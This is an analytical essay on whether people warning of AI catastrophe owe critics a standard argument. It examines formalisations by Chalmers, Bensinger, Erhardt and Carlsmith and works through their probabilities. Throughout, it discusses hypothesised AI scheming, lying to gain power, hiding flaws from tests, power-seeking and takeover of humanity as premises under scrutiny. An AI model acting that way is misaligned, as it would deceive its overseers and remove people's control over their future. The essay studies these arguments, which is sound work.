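# Do People Who Warn of AI Catastrophe Owe Their Critics One Short, Standard Argument?

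## What critics are asking for

The AI risk case is any version of the argument that advanced artificial intelligence may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Its proponents have set it out in books, reports and many blog posts. Its critics, who reject or doubt it, often answer that they can find no single text to assess. These critics do not all want the same thing, so a proponent who satisfies one may not satisfy another.

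In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, posted on 15 December 2023, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for the best single article, or set of articles, arguing that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good; "x-risk" is existential risk.) Barnett planned to write a rebuttal, preferably one that answered direct quotations. Barnett listed twelve points of disagreement with most effective altruists, including whether AIs would unite against humans and whether engineers get only one try at making them safe. Barnett also listed seven points on which he sided with the proponents against other critics, including that AIs will become vastly smarter than people and will probably pursue goals. A critic who accepts that much needs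 to know which of the remaining steps the proponents rely on.

The obvious candidate was a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which builds the case from six premises and gives each a probability. Barnett thought the report reasonably comprehensive but hesitated because Carlsmith had originally put the total risk at only 5% before 2070. People who think the risk is much higher presumably have other reasons or weigh the same ones differently, so they could dismiss a rebuttal of the report. Carlsmith raised his estimate in May 2022, but Barnett could not tell whether he had found new arguments or reconsidered the old ones.

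Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that no such article existed, or none that seemed both up to date and reasonable, and offered three partial texts. Barnett found something missing in each. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* assumes that nobody takes such countermeasures, but Barnett thought it extremely likely that somebody would. Carlsmith's later *Scheming AIs* seemed to address whether AIs would sometimes lie to gain power, but not whether they would do so badly enough to cause a catastrophe. Barnett disputed nothing important in the third text, which was about how fast AI might improve. Greenblatt called these descriptions reasonable, with a small reservation about the second, and sketched how the rest of the argument might go: powerful AIs may well scheme, with nobody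 able to stop them from scheming, and they may take over before anyone learns how. Greenblatt added that neither step was trivial.

Three days after asking, Barnett chose Cotra's post and *Scheming AIs* as the closest texts to a detailed case that researchers were still broadly comfortable endorsing, partly because Google DeepMind's safety team seemed to consider Cotra's post the closest existing account of the threat they had in mind. One reader had suggested *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but warned that it was no "canonical" answer. Barnett disagreed with that list even more strongly than with the other two texts, but didn't choose it because critics had already written a good deal about MIRI's version and much less about what more mainstream researchers believe.

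Two years later, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that there was "no standard argument to respond to". They took a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the closest thing to a canonical case. Their essay discusses neither of the texts that Barnett had picked in 2023.

### The case in one paragraph

Companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and they may well succeed. They will want systems that pursue goals over long periods, because these are worth more than systems that only answer questions. Engineers train and test a system rather than writing its goals in by hand, so the goals it ends up with may differ from the ones they intended. Giving a system the intended goals is called alignment. Almost any goal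 is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to interfere, so agents with very different goals would seek the same means, a thesis called instrumental convergence. A sufficiently capable system whose goals leave out human welfare would therefore have both a reason to take control and the ability to do so. If its makers fail to notice or prevent this in time, people lose control of their future permanently, and may all die.

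Short versions like this are not hard to find. The research group AI Impacts has one in four lines, which ends with AIs directing the future in ways at odds with human welfare. Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, takes the same number of steps to the milder conclusion that "This can all end very badly." (Linch is the pen name of Linchuan Zhang.) The blog post *The Basic Case For Doom* has a blunter ending. Its four premises are that we will build superintelligent AI, that it will pursue long-term goals, that we will fail to align it, and that an unaligned AI of this sort will kill everyone or do something similarly bad. The blogger gives them odds of 50% (within a decade), 60%, 30% and 70%, and multiplies:

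0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.06

Multiplying the figures works only if each one is the chance of that premise given that the earlier ones hold. The product is also only 6%, below the 10% that Barnett had asked for, so this version would have had the same problem as Carlsmith's report.

An argument of this kind is conjunctive: its conclusion follows only if all its premises hold together. Two further words describe how well such an argument does its job. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and sound if it is valid and the premises are true as well. An everyday example:

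> Every shop in this street closes on Mondays, and the bakery is in this street.
> So the bakery closes on Mondays.

That argument is valid, but it is unsound if the baker sells bread on Mondays, because the first premise is then false. Numbering the premises makes validity much easier to check, but it doesn't change how doubtful each premise is.

They also help a reader catch equivocation, the use of a word in one sense in one premise and in another sense in the next:

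> A bank is a good place to leave money, and we are having our picnic on the bank, so this is a good place to leave your wallet.

The meaning of "goal" matters to the AI risk case. A commenter on *The Basic Case For Doom* asked whether its second premise meant goals of the AI's own or goals that people give it, and pointed out that companies have every incentive to build the obedient kind. If commercial incentives support only the claim that AIs will have assigned goals, and the later premises need AIs with goals of their own, the second premise doesn't support the later ones. The blogger could answer that the post uses "goals" in a minimal sense, the ability to plan long-term for some aim, and that its third premise is that training may miss the aim its designers had in mind. That answer is consistent, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on the third premise, to which the blogger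 assigns a probability of only 30%.

Some proponents do not think their case has this shape. Bensinger (2023) wrote in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that people's actual reason for expecting ruin from AGI (artificial general intelligence) is not a crisp deduction but many lines of evidence, and that which ones mattered most varies from person to person. Philosophers call this a cumulative case, meaning one supported by many separate pieces of evidence, none of which is strictly needed. Wet pavements, dripping trees and people folding umbrellas make a cumulative case that it has rained, and somebody who explains away the umbrellas weakens it only a little. Likewise, a critic who refutes one line of evidence for AI risk weakens the overall case only a little. This is a respectable way to believe something, but it makes the critic's job very hard to finish, and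 a proponent who relies on it should be able to say roughly how much each line of evidence counts.

### Six complaints

"There is no single argument to respond to" can mean at least six things, and the remedies differ.

One complaint is that the argument is scattered. An editor could fix this in a week with a reading list or a compilation, without anyone having to agree to anything new. One reader of Barnett's question suggested a PDF collecting a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky. Barnett was willing to answer several articles instead of one. Critics' arguments are scattered too. In *Against Doom & Pause AI* (2026), Gyges set out to gather the case against inevitable catastrophe and produced a list of links, many of them to one researcher's alignment writings "scattered across the last few years of blog posts".

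A good summary answers the separate complaint about length, which proponents make too. In a note introducing the four-step case, Linch faulted earlier introductions for extraneous detail, overcomplicated analogies, replies to insiders' disputes and jargon, then admitted that the new article still had some of these faults. But a short text omits things that readers also ask for, and adding them all would make it long. Barnett had asked for a comprehensive text. Another reader of the same thread, titotal, seconded the request and wanted at least a vague outline of how AI would cause extinction, a detail that summaries tend to leave out. Commenters on *The Basic Case For Doom*, which is about as short as such a text can be, asked for definitions, such as whether a superintelligence is 10% or a hundred times smarter than a person.

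A third complaint is that proponents have no agreed version of the argument, which no single author can fix. A canonical statement would be one text that proponents agree to be judged by. A representative statement is weaker, because many proponents broadly endorse it but none is bound by it. Barnett used the title to ask for a representative statement. The outline in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) is a fair example, since Grace drew it from "countless conversations" among people worried about AI, in order to list the holes in it.

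Turning a representative statement into a canonical one would be difficult because proponents disagree. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) traced how Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had combined the alignment problem with a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later dropped the jump and kept the alignment problem, while others turned to misuse or to war between great powers. Adamczewski found the newer arguments generally less detailed, and found it unclear which of them motivated whom. Greenblatt, in the replies to Barnett, put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 25% and thought extinction unlikely even then, a much weaker claim than the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Any proponent could offer a more modest remedy by saying which version they hold and which steps they would give up.

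The complaint about form is easier to answer. Barnett and colleagues objected that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not cleanly lay out their premises" and argue through parables instead. A numbered list of premises with a conclusion meets this objection, and several such lists exist. Critics then have to say which premise is false or too weakly supported, instead of objecting to the style.

Some critics want the argument published in a journal, so that referees check it and there is a fixed text to cite. A published paper supplies both. In May 2024 a reader added a link to a new journal paper to Barnett's thread, and Barnett replied to it briefly. Eighteen months later Barnett and two co-authors were still writing that the field had no standard argument. The paper's publication is consistent with that claim, because referees who certify a paper as competent cannot make other proponents adopt it.

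The most serious complaint is that the arguments change when somebody attacks them, while the conclusion stays the same. Barnett and colleagues charge that Yudkowsky and Soares, faced with language models that mostly behave well, have always replied that their theory was compatible with the new evidence. Gyges predicts that "the goalposts will always move", and also complains that the people who expect doom have not changed their opinions at all. No summary or journal paper would answer this complaint. A dated text would help if its author said in advance what they expected to see in systems weaker than a superintelligence, and later recorded what they had withdrawn. Still, a change in the arguments is poor evidence of evasion when different people are making them. Christiano did not change Bostrom's argument by making a different one. The charge is fair only when the same person defends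 the same claim on new grounds without admitting that the old ones failed.

### What kind of debt

If proponents have not written the text a critic wants, they may or may not have failed in a duty, depending on what kind of duty is in question.

Someone who wants others to believe a claim has the burden of proof, meaning that others may decline to accept the claim unless that person supports it. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The coworker might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. Proponents tend to place the burden on people who are confident of safety. *The Basic Case For Doom* argues that nothing justifies extreme confidence that any of the four premises is false, so anyone who is sure of safety needs to explain why. These positions conflict less than they seem to. "AI will kill everyone"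 needs a great deal of support, "AI might well kill everyone" needs less, and "there is no appreciable risk" needs support too.

None of this requires a particular format. Proponents owe reasons for the version they hold, but a movement can hardly owe a text, because no one speaks for all of it. The lack of a standard text entitles critics to stay unconvinced, but it does not show that the conclusion is false.

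Barnett had offered to answer what proponents actually wrote, and a forum moderator promoted the question because this takes longer than writing up one's own impressions and is likely to produce more precise arguments. As a matter of courtesy, someone who makes that offer deserves a straight answer about what to read, and Barnett got several. In return, a critic who has been told which texts people rely on should answer those or explain the choice of another. One reader thought the search unnecessary and advised Barnett to set out his own position in plain terms, because governments were now discussing these questions and officials would not know the forum's literature.

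Proponents' obligation to explain their argument is strongest in politics, where many of them want laws. One respondent to Barnett held that any risk of extinction above 0.01% in the next century warranted a halt to all AI development for more than fifty years, enforced through international law. The people who would have to live under such a law never joined the argument, and nobody can expect them to reconstruct it from blog posts. They are also entitled to know which version of the argument supports which law. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, makes this point about the book's proposals for monitoring computer chips. It says those proposals follow from specific beliefs, such as that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI which other systems cannot monitor or counter. A legislator who accepts a looser version of the case for AI risk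 does not yet have a reason to vote for them.

The same demand applies to critics who are building the technology. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, whose stated long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. In February 2026, under a repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett wrote of working "actively and explicitly" to accelerate AI. Barnett says these views came before the company, and there is no need to doubt it. But people whose work such a company would automate have not agreed to that automation either, and they can ask the company to make its case in a form they can check.

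## David Chalmers's request for premises and a conclusion

In April 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers, known mainly for his work on consciousness, asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin". Bensinger quotes him as wanting it "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". Yudkowsky and others at MIRI use "AGI ruin" for the most pessimistic version of the AI risk case, in which the first AIs able to do science as well as people very probably kill everyone.

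Chalmers was sympathetic to warnings of AI catastrophe. In *The Singularity* (2010), he had regretted that academics neglected the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people, and had listed the end of the human race among the dangers. He was asking for premises and a conclusion because philosophers usually test claims in that form.

In *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, Erhardt (2023) describes Yudkowsky replying with lists of relevant considerations while Chalmers kept asking about the argument's structure. Chalmers was "still unclear on how it all fits together into an argument" and could find "no clear central chain of reasoning". Chalmers eventually suggested a formulation himself, which Erhardt mentions but does not reproduce. Erhardt thought the two had partly talked past each other.

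Anyone who wants to disagree needs the structure that Chalmers was asking for. Suppose a mechanic calls a car unsafe and mentions worn tyres, rust, an odd noise and an old battery. The owner can't tell whether new tyres would make the car safe, because the mechanic hasn't said whether the conclusion depends on the tyres or whether the rust alone is enough.

Some proponents agreed with Chalmers that the gap was embarrassing. Others had offered reasons why nobody had improved on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a statement of the case. In *AI #8: People Can Do Reasonable Things*, Mowshowitz (2023) called these reasons "excuses", although he is a proponent himself and expects people to lose control of the future by default once more capable AIs exist. He wanted a canonical explanation at every level of complexity that could adjust to each reader's objections and the premises they already accepted.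 Such an explanation would probably persuade more people than a fixed list of premises, but it would be less useful to a critic, who can't quote and rebut a text that changes with its reader.

Mowshowitz also described why proponents hesitate to give specifics. People ask for an example of how AI could kill everyone, then treat it as a prediction, find one step they doubt and stop worrying. The complaint is fair when the example is one of many possible routes. It doesn't apply to a premise the conclusion needs, because doubt about that premise is a good reason to doubt the conclusion.

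### The argument that Chalmers had already formalised

The 2010 article shows what Chalmers had in mind. It starts from an idea of the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities could therefore design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers turned this into three premises:

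1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, which Chalmers takes to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers concluded that there will be superintelligence. He allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, and added "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to forbid the research. He avoided defining it as anything that would prevent an intelligence explosion, because the conclusion would then mean little more than that the explosion will happen unless something prevents it.

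Chalmers worked this way because "one can see just what opponents need to deny", and then ask what follows from denying it. He suggested some objections himself. Opponents could argue that human-level AI won't arrive because the brain is more than a machine, or that AI won't go beyond human level because humans happen to be at a limit of possible intelligence. He thought the most promising target was an assumption behind the last step, that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A 10% gain might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, and then only 2.5% in the one after. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started, and no superintelligence would follow.

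A reader new to the subject could now see that a good deal depends on whether returns diminish, and could look for evidence about it. But the argument concludes only that superintelligence will exist. It leaves open what a superintelligence would do to people, which is the part Chalmers asked for on Twitter. At least one serious critic, Barnett, already grants that AIs will become vastly smarter than humans, so he doesn't dispute what Chalmers's three premises are meant to show.

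### How strong a default has to be

The most detailed reply came on 7 May 2023, when Bensinger published five premises with a long list of sources. He worked in communications at MIRI but posted the argument as his own attempt, without waiting for colleagues to endorse it, so it was not a canonical statement even of MIRI's views.

The premises concern "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. In paraphrase, with a short name for each:

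1. Motive: without a breakthrough in alignment, such systems will, as a strong default, want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
2. Values: without a breakthrough in alignment, such systems will, as a strong default, not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Ability: without a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, developers will, as a strong default, scale early systems up until they understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
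4. Link: if it is very likely that neither breakthrough will come before such systems do, then, given the premises about motive, values and ability, it is very likely that early systems will kill all humans.
5. No rescue: it is very likely that neither breakthrough will come in time.

So it is very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill all humans. "Early" means within five years of a developer correctly recognising that it could build such a system within a year.

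The argument is valid, but anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is too. The link premise is roughly a premise of this kind, so it has to be plausible in its own right. Bensinger calls it "fairly obvious at a glance".

The argument looks less obvious with numbers in it. Suppose "strong default" means that the premises about motive, values and ability each hold in 90% of cases. If no two ever fail in the same case, the failures add up to 30% of cases, and all three premises hold in only 70%. If the failures are independent, all three hold in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of cases. The highest possible figure is 90%, which requires the three premises to always fail together.

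| Chance of each premise | All three hold, at worst | All three hold, if independent | All three hold, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 51% | 80% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 97% | 91% | 91% | 97% |

These figures all assume no breakthrough. If the chance of no breakthrough is 90%, the guaranteed 70% falls to 63%. The true figure could be higher because, as Bensinger points out, a breakthrough might be too small to prevent the catastrophe. Even so, a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 90% needs each default to be about 97% certain before relying on the link premise, unless the three defaults are closely connected.

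The premises may well be connected. Bensinger says that many of the supporting arguments bear on more than one premise, and if alignment is harder than engineers expect, the premises about motive and values are both more likely to hold. This is a reason to expect the probability that all the premises hold to be somewhat higher than it would be if they were independent, but it doesn't show how much higher.

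Bensinger foresaw the objection, writing that a critic could concede three strong defaults and still deny that they are jointly strong enough for "very likely". He would then either switch to a probabilistic argument or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make the link premise true, depending on the purpose of the conversation.

The stipulation rescues the link premise but makes the other three harder to accept. Someone who agreed that AIs will "as a strong default" not value human survival may have meant that this would happen nine times in ten. Under the new definition, they would have to consider whether it would happen 97 times in 100. Winning agreement in the ordinary sense and then drawing the conclusion in the stipulated sense would be equivocation. Bensinger avoids that by announcing the stipulation, but he then needs to show that each default is strong enough,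 and his post gives no numbers for them. Switching to probabilities would also require numbers, which Joe Carlsmith's report had already supplied for its own argument.

A reader who ends up at 40% still accepts that human extinction is almost as likely as not. The weakness therefore matters much less to someone deciding whether to worry than to someone defending the words "very likely".

Such wording is easily lost when the argument is simplified. A commenter on the post shared a version that GPT-4 had written for schoolchildren, and thought it pretty good. In it, the premise that AIs without regard for human survival will by default want to kill all humans if they can became the statement that such an AI "might want to harm us". Most people would accept that, but almost nothing follows from it, because a series of claims about what might happen can't support a conclusion about what is very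 likely.

The premises did give other commenters specific claims to dispute. One objected to the motive premise, arguing that an AI indifferent to people wouldn't want to kill them until it was confident that it could run the world's production without them. This doesn't refute the premise, because Bensinger claims only that such an AI would kill everyone if it had a sufficiently reliable way to do so at little loss to itself. But losing its supply of electricity and spare parts would be a large loss, so the ability premise must now cover replacing the human economy as well as defeating the human race. The same commenter also doubted the ability premise, since physical technology takes a lot of trial and error. Another argued that extra thinking brings diminishing returns when experiments are the bottleneck, much the kind of resistance that Chalmers had expected in 2010. Supporters answered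 that humans took over most of the planet within millennia without new physical adaptations, and that computers run far faster than brains.

Others asked whether "STEM-level" meant as good as an average person or as good as all of humanity together. Bensinger suggested perhaps the top 5% of Americans with doctorates in these subjects, and said he meant to include running experiments and using physical tools. His answers made the central concept clearer than the post had. They also show that more work remains after the premises are stated.

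Bensinger tailored the argument to the readers he imagined Chalmers had in mind, which further complicates a critic's task. He framed it around "goals" for that reason, although his usual statement of the case avoids the word and says that any plan able to push the world into a sufficiently hard-to-reach state tends to be dangerous. He also made it about human survival, although he cares more about the separate claim that AIs would create nothing of value in humanity's place. A philosopher who refuted the premise about goals might therefore be told that Bensinger's own reasons lie elsewhere. Bensinger says all this openly, and a reader can't ask for much more, but refuting an argument that its author holds partly for the sake of discussion achieves less than refuting one that he believes for the reasons given.

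### From most possible goals to a likely one

Five days after Bensinger, Erhardt published a version with sixteen numbered statements, some premises and some conclusions drawn from earlier ones. It uses the term "utility function" for a rule that scores possible outcomes and so represents what an AI is trying to achieve. This section uses "goals" instead.

The main argument runs as follows. A powerful AI will move the world a long way towards its goals. Most possible goals are hostile to human values, because different goals require the same limited resources. If most possible goals are hostile, an unreliable method of choosing a goal will most likely produce a hostile one. Developers will use gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a system's internal numbers step by step to improve its score on its training task. Gradient descent is an unreliable way to give a system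 goals. So developers will most likely end up with a powerful AI whose goals are hostile to human values.

The weak point is the step from "most possible goals are hostile" to "an unreliable method will most likely pick a hostile one". If 999 of a thousand possible goals are hostile and a training method picks the one harmless goal 60% of the time, the method is unreliable, but its most likely result is still the harmless goal. The number of hostile goals is evidence about the odds of getting one only if the method chooses among all thousand more or less at random.

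*Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* grants that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people, but points out that picking one at random would be bizarre and difficult. People will instead build minds from a very biased selection, more like "mind children".

A proponent could fix the step by defining an unreliable method as one that misses its target more than half the time. The argument would then need evidence that gradient descent misses that often, and counting possible goals adds nothing to that evidence. The count matters only in deciding how bad a miss would be, and for that the argument needs a premise that Erhardt doesn't state. If goals are like the salt in a soup, where a small error makes the soup slightly too salty, training that nearly succeeds gives people nearly what they wanted. But a near miss may be as bad as a random pick if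 goals are like telephone numbers, where one wrong digit reaches a stranger.

Many proponents believe the second. Bensinger supports the values premise partly by citing an argument that human values have many parts, and that getting even one wrong could destroy almost everything people would value in the future. This is a substantial claim that a critic can dispute. For example, a system that cares about people but has odd taste in architecture might be disappointing without being hostile. Erhardt's layout at least makes it easy to see where the missing premise would go.

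Erhardt argues that gradient descent is unreliable by comparing it to natural selection. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, yet it produced people who want food, sex, status and much else, and who don't usually try to have as many descendants as possible. Because gradient descent resembles natural selection, it will probably also instil substitutes for the intended goal. Erhardt labels this an argument from analogy, with a question mark.

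The analogy with evolution shows that an optimising process can produce minds that want something other than what the process selected for. A system trained to score well on a measure therefore need not care about the measure. But the analogy is weak evidence of how often training goes wrong, because it offers only one case and natural selection had no designer. Developers can examine a system, test it in many situations, change the training and start again. A commenter on Bensinger's post argued that evolution is not an agent and has no preferences, so people don't normally think of their own wishes as failed copies of evolution's.

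Proponents can also find differences between evolution and AI training that support their case. Bensinger quotes a passage according to which training largely lacks the pressures that made humans care about one another. Human ancestors, on this account, lived in groups, depended on people beyond their close relatives, and weren't clever enough to calculate what each kindness would gain them. So Erhardt's case that training is unreliable depends on the two processes being similar, while the case in Bensinger's source that AI's goals would be less humane than ours depends on a difference between them. Both can be right, since the processes can be alike in some respects and not in others, but neither can rely much on the comparison with evolution without explaining which similarities matter and why.

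One could instead study the goals of trained systems directly. Some of the sources on Bensinger's list argue that this evidence is limited, because problems that appear in highly intelligent systems may be absent from weaker and safer ones. If so, good behaviour in today's systems can't establish that more intelligent ones will be safe, and proponents have to rely more heavily on arguments like the one from evolution.

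Erhardt conceded that not all of the steps were deductively valid and asked readers for concrete improvements. The post received no comments on LessWrong, the forum where it appeared.

### Whether a cumulative case excuses the lack

Nobody at MIRI had written such a text before Chalmers asked. Bensinger's first explanation is that the case is cumulative, and that people weigh its evidence differently and find it hard to say exactly which observations persuaded them. He quotes his colleague Nate Soares, whose main reason for thinking alignment difficult was his own experience of working on it.

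This may accurately describe how people came to believe in AI ruin, but Chalmers had asked about the argument for it. Many doctors recognise a disease from experience long before they can list the signs they relied on. They can still write those signs down afterwards, and a colleague who doubts the diagnosis will want them to.

A cumulative case can be explicit too. Suppose a proponent starts by giving ruin a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then finds five separate pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if ruin is coming as if it isn't. Each piece doubles the odds:

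1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32/9

Odds of 32 to 9 are a probability of about 78%. If a critic completely explains away one piece of evidence, the odds fall to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if all five pieces repeat one observation, the odds are only 2 to 9, or 18%. The best way to challenge such a case is therefore to ask whether its pieces of evidence are independent.

Overlap among Bensinger's supporting arguments weakens the case when they are treated as a body of evidence, because the same consideration may be counted several times. In a chain of premises, overlap helps the proponent, because premises that tend to be true together have a higher joint probability. Proponents who use that point to answer the objection about strong defaults should expect critics to respond with the problem of double counting.

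A conclusion also has the same necessary conditions whether people reach it by deduction or from a mixture of experience and argument. An AI can't kill everyone unless it becomes able to and something leads it to do so. Anyone who thinks this outcome is 90% likely must therefore think each condition is at least 90% likely. Proponents can list these conditions without claiming to have deduced their view from them, as long as they word the conditions broadly enough. For example, Bensinger thinks that if no single AI could kill everyone, several would cooperate to do it, so his view doesn't require the premise "one AI will be able to kill everyone".

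People who warn of AI catastrophe give different weights to the reasons for believing in it, so they can't all agree to be judged by one text. That is a good excuse for the lack of a canonical statement, but it doesn't excuse each of them from writing their own. Bensinger wrote his within weeks of Chalmers's question.

Differences among listeners don't settle the question either. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave a short version of the case and then said a better answer would depend on what the host wanted to know: how AIs get smarter, whether they can, why they would want strange things, why that would lead them to kill us, or how they would do it. Proponents are surely right that a conversation should start where the listener is stuck, but these are only about five questions, most of them close to Bensinger's premises on ability, values and motive. A text that answered all five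 would let each reader turn to the one that troubled them.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Adumbrations on AGI from an outsider* made the stronger claim that a true idea needn't have an explanation that is both short and convincing. The commenter wrote that a lay person who comes to fully understand a point of cutting-edge research is by then no longer a lay person. This is a fair reply to people who want to be persuaded in five minutes, but Chalmers hadn't asked for a short argument or one that would convince him immediately. A hundred-page argument could have met his request if he could tell what purpose each page served.

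Bensinger's admissions largely confirm the complaint about the parts of the argument that nobody had written up. Once Chalmers had premises, he asked for canonical, "or at least MIRI-canonical", cases for some of them, especially those about motive, values and the absence of a rescue. There was plenty to cite on values, but on motive Bensinger knew of no good text that fully captured MIRI's reasons for thinking that such AI systems will pursue goals at all. MIRI had also never written a canonical account of why these systems would be so powerful, and had published no detailed treatment of "pivotal acts", the drastic uses of AI by which a careful developer might stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

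Bensinger didn't think that MIRI had a centralised argument for the premise that no breakthrough will come in time, either. He said that MIRI was much more interested in changing the situation than in describing it, and that if things were going well the premise should look like a moving target. That is a sensible way for a small organisation to spend its time, but the prospect of change is hardly a reason not to describe the situation and date the description. Of the premises, this is also the one that governments could do most to make false, by agreeing to slow or stop the work, and they would need to know what sort of agreement would be enough.

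## Joe Carlsmith's six premises with probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) had been public for two years when Chalmers asked for premises and a conclusion. In it, Carlsmith set out what he saw as the core argument for concern and gave each premise a probability. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It wasn't quite what Chalmers wanted, because he had asked for the argument that AI will very probably kill everyone, and Carlsmith's probabilities combined to about 5%.

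The argument is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would do for those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". In plain words, and with the short names that he and his reviewers used, the premises are:

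1. Timelines: by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they actually meet, than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to use.
4. High-impact failures: some systems in use will seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
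5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for Disempowerment, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

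| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises, with a combined probability of 5.4%, already complete the AI risk case, since permanent human disempowerment is one of the outcomes it warns of. The sixth adds a judgement about how bad that would be.

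Carlsmith argues mainly for the middle four premises. The 65% for Timelines is his own forecast, informed by other research at Open Philanthropy, and he invites readers to replace it. A reader who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 gets an overall probability of 7.9% instead of 5.1%. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build such systems because planning and an understanding of the world seem useful for many tasks, though he allows that collections of specialised systems might do the same work.

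Carlsmith is torn on Alignment difficulty. He expects it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power in any circumstances, because training doesn't let developers set objectives directly. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it meets. They can limit what it is able to do, monitor it and test it, and he expects ordinary tests to expose many problems unless the system hides them.

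If such systems are still tempting to use, Carlsmith thinks the less careful developers will use them and put pressure on the rest. But smaller accidents should have alarmed people by then. A trillion dollars of damage is also only about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the loss of all human control. And societies sometimes draw back from a technology, as the United States did when it cut back nuclear power after well-known accidents. Carlsmith thinks such corrections could be enough, but they could fail if AI improves very fast or if safe systems cost much more than dangerous ones.

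### What the 5% means

The conclusion follows from the last three premises alone. If APS systems do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, if this grows into permanent disempowerment, and if that is an existential catastrophe, then the catastrophe happens whether or not anyone had strong incentives to build the systems. The premises about incentives and alignment difficulty explain why a reader should expect the rest. Multiplying in their probabilities leaves out scenarios where those premises are false but catastrophe happens anyway. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, or accidentally deploy one that nobody thought attractive to use.

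The same holds for any valid argument: the joint probability of the premises is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, because other routes may lead there too. In full:

chance of catastrophe = chance that all six premises hold + (chance that they don't all hold × chance of catastrophe in that case)

If the last of these is 2%, the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 7%. That increase is close to the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add. The 5% is a lower bound only for someone who accepts his figures for the premises. It also covers only catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, and leaves out those in which people misuse AI systems that obey them. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can make a risk look small by moving part of it into another category.

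A critic who refutes one premise has therefore not shown that the conclusion is false. But Carlsmith wrote that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his premises were false. It is useful for a proponent to say this in advance, because the critic then knows what a successful rebuttal would achieve.

He asked readers to hold the figures lightly. Putting in his lowest and highest reasonable guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. By March 2022 it had gone up. Carlsmith, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, told a student audience that he had raised his figures for the four middle premises in particular and was now somewhere above 10%. A note of May 2022 in the report gives the same total. It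 doesn't take much to double the estimate. Adding ten points to each of those four premises is enough:

0.65 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

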